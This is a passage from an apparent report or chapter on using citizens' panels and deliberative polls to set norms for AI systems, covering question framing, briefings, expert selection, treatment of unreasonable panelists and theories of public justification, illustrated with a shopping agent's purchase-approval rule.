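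The question can also be broader. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes asking people around the world what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", and what it should never be allowed to do. In *Better Together?*, an Austrian study, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked participants whether a public employment agency should deploy an algorithm that predicts jobseekers' chances of finding work, and let them reject it. The agency had put the system on hold in 2021 after privacy objections.

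### Writing the options

In a deliberative poll, participants can only rate the proposals in the questionnaire. Chang and colleagues asked participants in Meta's first forum on generative AI about two versions of a proposal that chatbots should draw perspectives from organizations in the user's country. The table shows the percentage in favor of each version after deliberation.

| Version | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
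|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regardless of the organizations' human rights records or treatment of marginalized groups | 44 | 30 | 34 | 39 |
| Unless the perspectives conflict with fundamental human rights or marginalize some groups | 61 | 70 | 68 | 62 |

The gap between the two versions was 18 points in Brazil and 40 in Germany, while deliberation moved support for either version by no more than 13 points in any country. The versions describe different policies, so people could reasonably answer them differently. But the organizers could have reported that Germans reject the use of national sources if they had offered only the first version, or that Germans welcome it if they had offered only the second. Including both lets readers see how much the condition mattered.

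Small differences in wording may matter too. Three proposals in the same forum said that chatbots should use past conversations "to offer the best user experience". This wording includes a benefit in the proposal itself and leaves the costs to the list of pros and cons. A skeptical organizer could have described much the same practice by writing that chatbots should "keep records of what users tell them". Similarly, the purchase clause could say that an agent "checks with you" or that it "interrupts you".

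An organizer who decides the order of votes can have even more influence. In the three-way cycle described earlier, two-thirds of a panel prefer "always ask" to "ask above a set sum", two-thirds prefer "ask above a set sum" to "never ask", and two-thirds prefer "never ask" to "always ask". Suppose an assembly votes between two of these options and then puts the winner against the third. If it starts with "always ask" and "ask above a set sum", "always ask" wins the first vote but loses the second to "never ask". If it starts with "ask above a set sum" and "never ask", the final winner is "always ask". Whichever option the organizer saves for last will win, even though every vote is free and fair. Deliberative polls avoid this problem when participants rate each option separately.

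### Framing the briefing

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that draws attention to some considerations more than others. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson, in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), tested whether conversation protects people from frames. Participants read one of two versions of an article about a proposal to limit money in American election campaigns. One presented the issue as a matter of free speech, and the other as a matter of special interests. The version people read influenced their opinions, even after they discussed the proposal with others who had read the same version. The effect disappeared in groups that mixed readers of both versions. Where it did appear, it had faded about ten days later.

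Mini-publics usually mix people with different opinions, but they give everyone the same briefing. The experiment suggests that discussion may not remove the influence of a briefing with a single frame. Framing should have less influence if the briefing gives arguments on both sides, or if panel members arrive with frames of their own.

Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren, in *Deliberative Democracy and Framing Effects* (2014), argue that a well-designed mini-public can expose frames because it brings together people who see an issue differently and gives them time and help to notice how each side describes it. Mauro Barisione is more doubtful, and warns in *Framing a Deliberation* (2012) that how a discussion is first framed can strongly influence its outcome, which makes the organizers' own framing a problem too.

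The Snohomish County assembly offers some support to both sides, because members could recognize how the question was framed but didn't have the power to change it. Several noticed that it left out the environmental effects of data centers, but their recommendations on the subject ended up in an appendix. Challenging the framing would have been even harder in Meta's 2023 forum, where the software limited each contribution to 45 seconds.

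Participants in that forum received a 50-page information pack. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies research on human behavior, developed the educational materials, and an advisory committee vetted the briefing. The consultancy describes an ongoing partnership with Meta, which sponsored the forum, and offers to help other organizations run similar events. It had a commercial reason to keep Meta happy, though this does not show that the materials were slanted.

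Changes in participants' beliefs provide a rough check. Chang and colleagues asked people in four countries before and after the weekend whether they agreed with eight statements about chatbots. Agreement with the three favorable statements, such as that chatbots help people become more creative, rose in every country, or 12 cases out of 12. Agreement with the five unfavorable statements rose in 12 cases out of 20. Participants became more likely to agree that chatbots replicate biases in their training data, by 11 points in Spain and 12 in the United States. In all four countries, they became less likely to agree that chatbots will make students lose their ability to think critically.

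Participants left with a more favorable view of the technology overall, although the event did not hide its faults. A slanted briefing could have caused this, but so could a fair one if participants began with exaggerated fears or if fewer of them answered "don't know" the second time. These figures are also not adjusted for changes in the control group. To tell these explanations apart, the organizers would have had to give some participants a different briefing.

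### Picking the experts

Experts can change a panel's view of its briefing, since they answer questions that the briefing's writers did not foresee. *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (2020), by Jennifer Roberts and colleagues, is a case study of the role of witnesses in three Scottish citizens' juries on wind farms. Witnesses in such juries may be there to inform or to persuade, and jurors need to know which. In a 2019 handbook chapter on experts in democratic innovation, Ruth Lightbody and Roberts treat the selection of witnesses as political, because whoever chooses them also decides what counts as expertise.

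For the purchase clause, an engineer could explain how often agents misread a price. An occupational therapist could explain what someone with limited use of their hands has to do to get past a confirmation screen, though someone with that disability could explain it better. An organizer who sees the clause as a technical matter will probably invite only the engineer.

At Meta's forums, participants put their questions to a panel of what Meta calls industry experts, who clarify contested issues, present new tradeoffs and correct misinformation. Correcting misinformation gives the panelists considerable authority, because they have to decide which statements are misinformation and which are merely disputed. For the Industry-Wide Forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab had academics and nonprofits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vet the briefing for balance and accuracy.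 Some of these reviewers then served as expert panelists. This saves time, and the reviewers know the briefing well enough to explain it, but if they overlooked an objection when they read the draft, they may overlook it again when they answer questions.

### Why AI is hard to brief people on

A briefing on AI agents has less evidence to draw on than one on prisons or wind farms, which can use decades of public records. Experts also disagree about much of the evidence on AI agents. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI "may become radically more powerful" within a decade. The word "may" leaves open how likely this is, which a panelist deciding how much to trust a shopping agent would want to know.

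Companies also hold much of the relevant knowledge, as Chwalisz pointed out. Suppose a consumer group tells a panel that it received 400 complaints about wrong purchases. This is a serious problem if agents made 10,000 purchases in that period, but it may be a minor one if they made ten million. Only the developer and the payment company know the total. They also know how many users switch off approvals and how many abandon an order at the approval screen, and they can decide which of these figures to share.

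Even an accurate briefing soon goes out of date. Meta's forum in October 2023 was about chatbots. By the next forum, a year later, users had begun to try agents that act on their behalf. CIP warned that companies were already deploying agents while people debated how much autonomy agents should have.

Organizers usually respond to uncertainty about the future by inviting people who disagree. This fails if they are all wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. At least half of the forecasters were therefore too low by 20 points or more, and a briefing could easily have quoted two of them who disagreed with each other but were both that far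 off.

The same thing could happen with the purchase clause. Suppose a panel thinks approvals are worth the trouble if agents would otherwise make more than 10 wrong purchases per 1,000. Its briefing quotes a skeptic who expects 40 the following year and an enthusiast who expects 12. The panel supports the clause, as it should if either of them is right. If the actual number is 4, both forecasts were too high, and giving them equal space in the briefing did not correct for that. Faster progress could also have the opposite effect, if people trust better agents with larger sums or if criminals use better AI to deceive them.

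The other four forecasts suggest that briefing writers can often predict roughly how a measurable skill will improve over a year. They should be more cautious about broader or longer-term predictions, such as how many people will trust agents with their savings.

Leaders of AI companies may know about systems that outsiders have not seen, but they are not independent experts, because they gain from high expectations. It seems better to include them than to leave them out, and to print next to each expert's forecast what that person predicted a year or two earlier and what happened.

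Organizers can also ask for recommendations that depend less on forecasts. A panel could decide that agents must ask before buying until independent tests show fewer than 10 wrong purchases per 1,000. Whether agents must ask would then depend on test results, and the panel would need to decide only how many errors people should have to put up with. That is mainly a question of values, on which ordinary people have as much claim to be heard as experts. The panel could also set a date after which the developer may no longer cite its verdict without consulting a new panel.

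### Boards and witnesses

The most common safeguard is an advisory board whose members disagree with one another. It works best against claims that one side knows to be false, since a retailer on the board will object if the briefing exaggerates the number of refunds. It works less well against omissions that both sides share. Boards that work by consensus may also remove every sharp argument to avoid objections, leaving a text that teaches readers little. An organizer could instead let each member add a page of dissent. Who appoints the board also matters a lot. The reviewers that Stanford named for the Industry-Wide Forum came from universities and nonprofits, with no shopkeepers listed.

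Participants can fill some of the gaps in the briefing by calling witnesses themselves. A panelist who wonders how approvals affect blind users could ask to hear from one. The organizers then have to find the witness and bring them in before the panel votes, and a weekend event doesn't leave time for that. Participants also have to know that an issue exists before they can ask about it. Organizers could help by showing them the questions that earlier panels and members of the public raised.

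The Austrian study tried a simpler way to give people control over what they learn. Schmude and colleagues wrote 36 short explanations of the employment algorithm, each answering one question. Participants chose which explanations to read, though the researchers had decided which questions to answer. The study compared 8 focus groups with 12 people who worked alone. The explanations helped the groups find arguments for and against deploying the system. People who worked alone studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the tasks, but missed having others to talk to. With 43 participants, the study can't show how large these differences would be elsewhere, but it suggests that panelists should have time to read alone before they meet.

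AI could write such explanations on request and keep them up to date. But Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading AI models with the World Values Survey and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent in any of 88 countries. If a developer's own model wrote the briefing for a panel on AI norms, the developer would in effect be writing it.

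### Rival briefings

To test a briefing's influence more directly, the organizers could ask consumer advocates to write one briefing on the purchase clause and retailers to write another, then assign participants to them at random. If support were 75 percent in one half and 45 percent in the other, the developer would know that neither figure represents what informed people think, because support depends so much on who wrote the briefing. If the figures were 70 and 66 percent, the result would look much more robust. With 150 people in each half, however, the true difference could still be as large as 15 points, and with a panel of 100 the organizers could detect only very large effects.

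The organizers could then mix the two halves and have them discuss the clause again and retake the questionnaire. This would apply Druckman and Nelson's method to a real decision. If the difference disappeared, the final result would be better evidence of considered opinion than either half's first answer. If it remained, the organizers should publish both figures.

Rival briefings cost more than a single briefing, and they can all miss the same issue. The organizer also still chooses the question, and could commission two excellent briefings on safeguards without ever asking whether companies should sell the product.

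### Independent conveners

Someone other than the developer could run the whole process. The most ambitious recent proposal comes from Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who advised OpenAI's program on democratic inputs, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay on how fast companies should develop the most powerful AI systems, they propose a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI laboratories and national governments.

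Landemore and Tang compare the race between developers to a "stag hunt," in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Suppose a safe, shared pace is worth 4 to each developer, racing is worth 2 whatever the others do, and holding back while others race is worth nothing. A developer should then hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that the others will too. Nobody needs to force the developers to cooperate, but each needs assurance that the others will. Landemore and Tang think this requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators employee-level access, but evaluators who are engaged by the laboratories and apply the laboratories' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival.

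The same reasoning applies to a panel on a much smaller matter. If a developer picks the experts and the panel then votes against purchase approvals, a consumer group has little reason to believe that the panel heard the best case for approvals. The group would have more reason to believe this if neither the developer nor its competitors had controlled the choice of experts.

Governments are an obvious alternative, but they have interests of their own. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes an official of the US Federal Trade Commission, the agency responsible for consumer protection, as saying that the country must "absolutely" win the race to superintelligence. An agency with that aim might not choose the most cautious witnesses. Austin does not trust the industry's alternative either, a standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up and paying for.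 They modeled it on the self-regulating body for American stockbrokers, but without the government regulator that oversees that body.

Full independence is hard to achieve, and Landemore has also argued for less than that. In the August essay, Landemore proposed starting with a consultation on the companies' own platforms, because no one else can reach hundreds of millions of people within weeks. The United Nations would later convene a final assembly so that the companies would not own the process. The United Nations is itself made up of governments, though it answers to many rather than one.

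A panel's funding is probably easier to separate from the developers than its data is. Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust and cannot take the money back, and several developers could set up a similar trust for panels on AI norms. The convener would then choose the question, the briefing and the experts without worrying about the next contract. But a convener with no ties to the developers has no access to their records, and would still need to know how many purchases led to those 400 complaints. The developers would have to promise the data along with the money, before they knew what the panel would ask.

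## Should people with unreasonable views sit on the panel?

A lottery that works well will select people with repugnant opinions roughly in proportion to their share of the public. Political liberals, the public reason theorists who follow Rawls, think rules need to be justified only to reasonable citizens. If they are right, a representative panel will usually include some people whose rejection of a rule doesn't count against its justification.

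Imagine a developer asks a panel of 100 how its AI system should treat users of different religions. Forty-eight members want it to serve everyone on the same terms. Another 42 want the same rule with an exception for religious organizations, so that a church could limit its prayer chatbot to its members. The other 10 want the system to refuse to serve one religious minority.

### Rawls's two marks and Quong's constituency

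Rawls calls citizens reasonable if they are willing to offer and keep fair terms of cooperation and accept that sincere people will disagree about deep questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this acceptance to what Rawls calls the burdens of judgment, the ordinary reasons why people who think carefully still disagree. For example, evidence is often complex, concepts are vague, and people's lives lead them to weigh values differently. Someone who accepts this will not expect the law to enforce her religion, since she knows that other people can reason well and reject it.

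Neither mark has much to do with intelligence or manners. A panelist who votes against the purchase clause can easily have both marks, and the section "Can a majority on the panel stand in for justification to each person?" considers such dissenters. The ten seem to lack the first mark. They also seem to fail Rawls's criterion of reciprocity, since it is hard to see how they could think the minority, as equals, might reasonably accept their proposal. Rawls (1997) writes in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* that denying people basic liberties normally violates this criterion, and his first example is religious liberty. Refusing someone a chatbot is a lesser wrong than banning their worship, but it becomes serious if people need the chatbot to apply for jobs.

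The philosopher Jonathan Quong, interviewed by Marshall in *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, acknowledges how much this approach idealizes. He thinks laws need to be justified only to the reasonable people who would live in a well-ordered liberal society. These people, by definition, accept that citizens are free and equal and that society should be a fair system of cooperation. Quong does not try to justify these ideas to people who reject them, and doubts that anyone could.

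The members of this constituency are hypothetical, as Billingham (2017) emphasizes in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*. No actual panelist therefore belongs to it, and a panelist's vote is at most evidence of what its members would accept. A theorist of this kind would discount the ten votes for refusal because they depend on a premise that nobody in the constituency holds.

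The restriction is needed because public justification gives each person something close to a veto. Without it, one committed bigot's objection could defeat the justification for a rule against discrimination, and a would-be murderer's could defeat the justification for the law against murder. On a panel that decides by majority, the ten who oppose equal service are outvoted, but the restriction still matters when someone cites their dissent as evidence that the rule is unjustified.

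Quong thinks people outside the constituency keep their rights as citizens, but that nobody has a protected right to act in order to deny others equal standing, as neo-Nazis do when they march. He would still be very wary of letting the state stop them, because governments can abuse that power to target minorities' speech. A developer who followed Quong could discount the ten votes but would have to keep serving the people who cast them.

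### Objections to sorting citizens

Lafont, who opposes asking the public to defer blindly to mini-publics, also opposes choosing whom to argue with. Scientists can ignore long-disproved views to reach the right answer faster, but Lafont (2020) argues in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* that citizens who impose rules on one another owe a justification to everyone they coerce and must answer even wrongheaded views with counterarguments. In Lafont's example, a mother who is certain that her son is wrong about texting while driving still owes him an explanation that takes his views seriously. She may be just as certain when she forbids him to eat a vegan diet, yet arguing with him may change her mind.

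However, Lafont does not think the ten should get their way. On her account, a majority cannot settle questions of fundamental rights just by voting, so refusing service would be no more legitimate if 60 panelists wanted it. Lafont and Quong therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone owes the ten an answer. A developer could give them one without treating their continued refusal as a defeater, and Quong seems unlikely to object to such a small concession.

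Another objection is that whoever defines "reasonable" can decide the outcome. A liberal perfectionist, who thinks the state should promote worthwhile ways of life, could define reasonable citizens as people who share certain judgments about which lives are worthwhile. Perfectionist laws would then be justified to all reasonable citizens. Billingham finds nothing in Quong's arguments to show that Quong's definition is better, though he allows that someone might still find such an argument. Similarly, a developer could count panelists as reasonable only if they accepted that software may spend people's money, then announce that every reasonable panelist accepted the sale of shopping agents. A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians reports a related worry from the philosopher David Enoch, that too much idealization may exclude almost all real people.

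Some theorists exclude fewer people. Gaus starts from each person's own commitments and adds only a respectable amount of good reasoning. If one of the ten is hostile because she believes a false rumor about the minority, such reasoning should remove her objection, but it may not if her hostility follows from her deepest convictions. James Bohman would include everyone affected who is willing to join a respectful exchange of reasons. Organizers would find Bohman's test easier to apply than Rawls's, because they can see whether a panelist listens and replies.

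### Four ways to handle the ten panelists

The organizers could screen people before selection, screen the reasons panelists give, limit the options, or rely on discussion. The table shows how the vote would come out if nobody changed their mind.

| Response | What the ten can do | Same terms | Exception for religious organizations | Refuse service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen people | Nothing, because others take their seats | 53 | 47 | 0 |
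| Screen reasons | Speak, but not cast a valid vote for refusal | 48 | 42 | 0 |
| Limit the options | Speak, and vote for either remaining option | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| Rely on discussion | Speak, and vote as they like | 48 | 42 | 10 |

The first row assumes that the replacements divide like the other 90 members, and the third that all ten prefer the exception.

**Screening people** would require a test, such as a question on the application form about equal treatment. Suppose 100 of 1,000 volunteers would refuse service to a minority group, and the test identifies 80 of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 900. It would exclude 125 people, 45 of them by mistake, and still admit 20 of the 100 it was meant to exclude. The test would probably do worse once volunteers learned which answer the organizers wanted.

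Screening also removes people from questions on which their views are unobjectionable. Someone who is prejudiced against a religion may also have an agent that reorders her medication at night, and the panel on purchases would lose her knowledge of that. The organizers could keep her on the panel and report the purchase vote with and without the ten members whom screening would have removed. If 70 of 100 members favored the clause, including all ten, then 60 of the other 90 favored it, so the majority would not depend on the ten.

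**Screening reasons** excludes no one from the panel. Rawls lets citizens argue from a religious or philosophical doctrine at any time, provided that they also offer public reasons in due course. He applies this to nonreligious doctrines too, so an atheist who considers the minority's faith degrading has no advantage over a believer in a rival faith. Rawls meant the requirement for official political debate, and a company's panel would have to adopt it voluntarily.

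Lafont prefers to rank reasons rather than exclude any. Panelists could argue from whatever values they hold until someone objected that a proposal violated a fundamental right. They would then have to settle that objection before discussing anything else. This suits the test case well, because the ten could explain their views but could not outweigh the minority's equal standing by appealing to tradition or convenience.

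But people can learn to give acceptable reasons for unacceptable aims. One of the ten might say that members of the minority commit more fraud. The panel could then check that claim and discuss the principle that even an accurate average would not justify refusing service to the honest members. A private ballot doesn't record reasons, so to screen votes by their reasons, organizers would have to make panelists explain their votes and appoint someone to grade the explanations, which would favor articulate people.

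Adam Gjesdal's *Rights, Mini-Publics, and Judicial Review* proposes **limiting the options** a panel votes on. When US Supreme Court justices are bitterly divided over a basic right and expect the public to be divided too, they could convene a national panel chosen by lottery. Judges, lawyers and clerks would list the reasonable interpretations of the right, much as majority opinions and dissents already do, and panelists could suggest additions. The panel would study the interpretations with expert advisers, and its majority vote could replace the court's.

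Gjesdal wants to give an equal say to citizens who have the relevant information, reason validly and have considered objections from people who disagree. He admits that this standard is elitist, because such citizens may not want what uninformed citizens want. He also accepts that the panel will miss some reasonable views, particularly those that few people hold. Where basic liberal principles settle a question, he would apply them directly. The developer would therefore leave refusal of service off the panel's list of options and ask only about the exception for religious organizations.

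In the example, however, the ten members then tip the vote toward the exception, perhaps because it comes closest to what they wanted. Equal terms without an exception would have won among the other 90 members. This is less troubling if both options are reasonable, since the minority can live on fair terms under either.

A company would have more trouble than a court in writing a fair menu of options. Gjesdal thinks his panel would be protected from special interests because judges would set most of the agenda, but a developer that set the agenda would itself be a special interest. It could easily defend leaving out an option to refuse service to members of a religion, but a ban on shopping agents would be harder to leave out because a reasonable person could favor one.

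**Relying on discussion** means nobody has to sort people, reasons or options. Some evidence suggests that it can work. In April 2007, a national sample of 255 Bulgarians spent a weekend discussing policy toward the Roma, a poor and often segregated minority. *Deliberative Poll® Supports Integration of the Roma in Bulgarian Society* reports that 43 percent initially thought the Roma should live in separate neighborhoods, and that far fewer thought so afterward. Support for helping the Roma get adequate, legal housing rose. According to the Centre for Liberal Strategies, participants also questioned ministers and leading parliamentarians from all the major parties.

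This shows that a panel can move away from segregation without excluding people who favor it. Discussion might still not persuade a committed minority of ten, who may be the people least open to persuasion. Some participants may also have become more reluctant to admit prejudice, although a private questionnaire reduces that risk.

Discussion also burdens the people whose standing is in question. If the organizers divide the panel at random into groups of ten, a member of the religious minority has about a 63 percent chance of sharing a group with at least one person who wants the system to refuse them service. That member may have to defend their equality to a stranger before they can discuss anything else. Moderators can insist on civility, but the member may still have to listen to arguments for their exclusion.

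It seems best to combine open selection with a short list of protections that no vote can remove. The ten members would keep their seats, and the others would hear and answer their arguments, but the minority's access to the system would not depend on how well that discussion went. The developer should publish the list before the panel meets and let outsiders challenge it, because a long list could protect the developer's business as easily as anyone's rights.

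### Moderation as a test of reasonableness

Online exercises already screen what people propose, usually without describing it as a test of reasonableness. In Collective Constitutional AI, the researchers moderated the list of statements before the final selection, and one of their rules excluded "hateful or offensive statements". Huang and colleagues set their criteria in advance, based on existing guidelines for Polis, but acknowledge that applying them took some judgment. The research team, from Anthropic and CIP, made those judgments rather than the participants.

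A statement such as "The AI should refuse to help members of this religion" would presumably have failed. Participants then could not have voted on it, and the results would not have shown whether 1 percent or 30 percent agreed. Excluding the statement spares members of the religion from reading it but hides a fact that a developer might need to know.

Offensive language is also an imperfect sign of an unreasonable view. One person could politely propose that an AI system "respect local tradition" by turning away certain customers, while another demands equal treatment for the same customers in a sentence full of insults. A moderator who goes by tone might delete the demand for equality and keep the proposal to discriminate.

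Group-aware consensus also filters statements, and in the test case it would have been enough. If 5 percent of the larger opinion group and 20 percent of the smaller one supported refusal, the score would be 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, far below the 0.723 needed to pass. Moderation changes the final constitution only when it removes a statement popular enough to pass. A discriminatory statement could be that popular, because the score protects opinion groups, and a small religious minority might not form one. If 86 percent of each group agreed with a statement, it would score about 0.74 and pass, even if every member of the minority had voted against it.

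Moderators affect the outcome most when they delete statements that most participants would support. They may be protecting a minority from the majority or removing a popular opinion that the company finds inconvenient, and outsiders can't tell which from the finished constitution. Organizers could let them tell by publishing each deleted statement with the rule it broke, and by having a randomly chosen group of participants review disputed deletions. Those participants would have to read some hateful material, and a few might agree with it.

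## Can a majority on the panel stand in for justification to each person?

Suppose 20 of 100 panelists still vote against the purchase clause, and all 20 are reasonable in Rawls's sense. A rule has to be justified to each person, even when 80 percent support would easily win an election, so the developer needs to know why the 20 voted against it.

### Defeaters

When a rule must be justified to someone, a defeater is a reason that person has that is strong enough to make the rule unjustified to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other reasons can override or undercut a justification. The woman whose agent reorders her medication at night has an overriding reason. She may agree that approvals prevent serious mistakes, but a missed dose matters more to her. An undercutting reason weakens the case for the clause. If most users tap "approve" without reading, for instance,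 approvals may not prevent many mistakes.

Theorists disagree about which reasons can count as defeaters. The least demanding test is intelligibility, which requires that other people can see how a reason justifies the objection by the objector's own standards. Accessibility requires that the reason justify the objection by standards everyone has in common, and shareability also requires that everyone share the reason itself. The medication objection probably passes all three tests. If someone opposes the clause because she believes adults should bear the consequences of their own choices, her objection is intelligible, since anyone can see how it follows from her beliefs, but it fails the shareability test because many people do not share that belief.

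The more reasons a theory allows to defeat a rule, the fewer rules it can justify. The encyclopedia describes this "empty set" problem as the most powerful objection to public justification. Among 100 million users, someone will have a serious objection to almost any rule about purchases.

### Gaus's eligible set

Gerald Gaus replies that people should compare a rule with having no rule at all, not just with the rule they like best. According to a review of *The Order of Public Reason* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks people rank the reasonable rules on an issue differently but agree that any of them is better than none. Ganghof (2012), in *Does public reason require supermajoritarian democracy?*, describes how Gaus finds these rules. People first eliminate any proposal that everyone ranks below some other proposal, then any that at least one person considers worse than no coercive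 rule. Gaus calls the remaining proposals the optimal eligible set.

The table shows how three people might rank rules about when an agent must ask before buying.

| Rank | Traveler | Concert-goer | Shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every purchase | Above the user's limit | Above $50 |
| 2 | Above the user's limit | Above $50 | Above the user's limit |
| 3 | Above $50 | No rule | Every purchase |
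| 4 | Every purchase, twice | Every purchase | Every purchase, twice |
| 5 | No rule | Every purchase, twice | No rule |

All three would rather have the agent ask once than twice, so they eliminate "every purchase, twice" in the first step. In the second step, they eliminate "every purchase" because the concert-goer considers it worse than no rule. That leaves "above $50" and "above the user's limit," and two of the three prefer the user's limit. The shopkeeper loses this vote but still prefers the result to no rule, which gives him sufficient reason to accept it.

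The majority in this example chooses between two rules that are each justified to everyone as an improvement on no rule. A majority could not have justified "every purchase" to everyone, although two of the three people prefer it to no rule. Adding even one person can shrink the set of rules justified to everyone. If the woman with the nightly medication joins the group and her prescription costs $80, she may rank "above $50" below no rule, which would leave only the user's limit.

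A panel could apply this method by ranking the options, including "no rule". Suppose 15 of the 20 opponents of the purchase clause wanted a different version but preferred this one to no rule. Only the other five could then have a defeater. A yes-or-no vote would not distinguish between these two groups.

"No rule" is harder to define for an AI system than in law. If no law covers an activity, people are free to do as they like, but an agent whose model specification has no clause on approvals will still either ask for approval or not, depending on its training. The developer would have to tell panelists what the agent would do without a clause, and their rankings would depend on that description.

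Organizers also have to decide whether the panel votes on clauses one at a time or together. Gaus would justify laws separately if they have little effect on one another, such as a smoking ban and a corn subsidy. Purchase approvals and refunds do affect each other, since someone who would reject a $50 threshold by itself might accept it if the developer also refunded mistaken purchases automatically. A panel should therefore probably rank combinations of the two.

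People may also disagree about which rules are in the set. Lister (2011) thinks reasonable people will, and concludes that public justification can be an ideal but not a threshold that laws must pass to have authority. By contrast, Billingham argues in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification* that the correct view of public justification should govern even if some citizens don't consider the resulting laws publicly justified. If Lister is right, a developer should say that its rule has few known objections, not that it has passed a test.

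### Choosing a rule from the set

Gaus first relied on democracy to choose from the eligible set, much as players rely on an umpire. He later held that social evolution can also make the choice. A norm spreads for accidental reasons, and once enough people follow it, everyone has reason to follow it too. Approval screens could develop this way if companies copied one another until users expected the same screen everywhere. *Aggregating out of Indeterminacy* finds the evolutionary solution unsatisfactory and argues that social choice theory, the study of methods for combining individual rankings, can make the choice.

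*Democratic Public Justification* (2020), an article in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, grants that voting and deliberation take everyone's perspective into account and so could approximate what the balance of reasons favors. But it argues that neither, as usually conceived, is likely to be effective for reaching publicly justified decisions, and that using lotteries instead of elections could reduce their limitations.

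This gives some support to choosing panelists by lot, though a panel chosen that way still deliberates and usually votes. A lottery could also choose among the rules. If 60 panelists favor the user's limit and 40 favor $50, a majority vote always selects the user's limit, whereas drawing one ballot at random gives the $50 rule a 40 percent chance. As long as both rules are in the eligible set, everyone has reason to accept either result. If only one person considers a rule worse than having no rule, a lottery is no better than a vote at justifying it to that person.

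### Would a larger majority help?

Gaus thinks legislatures should require more than a simple majority to pass a law. A legislature can make a mistake by passing a law outside the eligible set or by failing to pass one inside it. He considers the first mistake worse because people who want to coerce others must justify doing so. A higher threshold makes that mistake less common.

Ganghof accepts Gaus's basic principles for the sake of argument but denies that they support a high threshold for passing laws. If people agree on which laws everyone prefers to no law, nobody needs extra protection against those laws. If they disagree, a high threshold makes bad laws harder to pass but also harder to repeal. Ganghof argues that a state coerces people when it enforces a law, which it may do for decades, not when legislators pass it, so old laws need justification as much as new ones. A general bias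 against new laws would even make it harder to cut a tax rate from 80 percent to 20.

A rule that agents must ask before every purchase similarly burdens users each time a request appears. Suppose this rule is already in place, and 79 percent of a panel wants to let users set a limit instead. Under a threshold of 80 percent, like the one in Snohomish County, the other 21 percent could keep the old rule in place. Ganghof considers a veto that would avoid this bias toward existing rules by letting a minority of, say, 35 percent strike down old laws as well as block new ones, but he doubts that such a system would be stable.

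He concludes that political equality favors majority rule or another neutral procedure unless special conditions apply, such as the existence of structural minorities. Users who have trouble with confirmation screens might be such a minority, because they could repeatedly lose votes on convenience and safety to people who don't notice the effort of tapping.

### The same reasons or different ones?

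The 80 votes in favor of the clause also need interpretation. Billingham, in *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, distinguishes two ways a law can be justified to everyone. In a consensus justification, everyone has the same sufficient reason to accept the law, while in a convergence justification their sufficient reasons differ. For example, a utilitarian might accept a law because it increases well-being, and a Christian because it accords with the Bible. Unlike most political liberals, Billingham thinks both kinds of justification are legitimate.

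A vote count doesn't show whether panel members share a reason for supporting a rule or have converged on it for different reasons. Suppose 50 supporters of the purchase clause mention control over their own money, 20 mention the cost of refunds, and 10 think debt is sinful and want to stop agents from buying on credit. Their answers suggest convergence, but all 80 might also agree that control over one's money is a good enough reason by itself, since people asked for a reason usually give the first that comes to mind. The organizers would have to ask them directly to find out.

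Jonathan Quong objects that convergence makes people insincere. A developer that sees nothing wrong with debt must think the ten religious supporters' reason is false, so it cannot sincerely tell them that the clause is justified to them. Billingham answers that people can be justified in believing something false. Aristotle, for example, had good grounds for thinking that the sun orbits the earth, given what he knew. Similarly, someone who rejects the authority of the Torah can see that a man who accepts it has a reason not to eat pork.

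This answer has limits because Billingham also accepts moderate idealization, under which reasons that rest on obvious errors don't count. If ten panelists support the clause only because they think it will stop card thieves, and the developer knows it won't, relying on their support would be manipulative.

Knowing the reasons also helps a developer predict how long support will last. If refunds became automatic and free, the 20 who were worried about their cost might change sides. Support would then fall from 80 to 60 without anyone changing their values, and a developer that had recorded only the total would not expect it.

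### People the panel misses

Leaving people off a panel affects which options are eligible more than it affects the vote share. Leaving one woman off a panel of 100 changes the vote by about one percentage point, but if she is the only member with a nightly $80 prescription, her absence also makes the "above $50" option eligible again.

If a group makes up a share *q* of the public, each randomly filled seat has a probability of 1 − *q* of going to someone outside the group. The probability that a panel of *n* people includes no one from the group is therefore about (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

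| Panel size | Misses a 2% group | Misses a 0.5% group | Misses a 0.1% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45% | 82% | 96% |
| 500 | under 0.01% | 8% | 61% |
| 1,000 | practically never | 0.7% | 37% |

If a product has 100 million users, a group that makes up 0.1 percent of them contains 100,000 people. A panel needs about 3/*q* people to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one member of a group, where *q* is the group's share of the users. That is 150 people for a 2 percent group and 3,000 for a 0.1 percent group. If people in the 2 percent group are half as likely as others to accept an invitation, and no quota makes up for it, a panel of 40 has about a 67 percent chance of including none of them.

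Even a panel that includes the group may give its objection little weight. A panel of 500 will include, on average, ten members of a group that makes up 2 percent of the population. If all ten vote against the purchase clause and everyone else votes for it, the developer will see 98 percent support.

An open call would be a cheaper way to find objections that defeat a clause. The developer could publish a draft clause, ask who would be worse off under it than under no clause, and have a panel examine the answers. An organized campaign could flood the call, but copies of the same objection would count only once. The call would still miss people who never hear about the draft.

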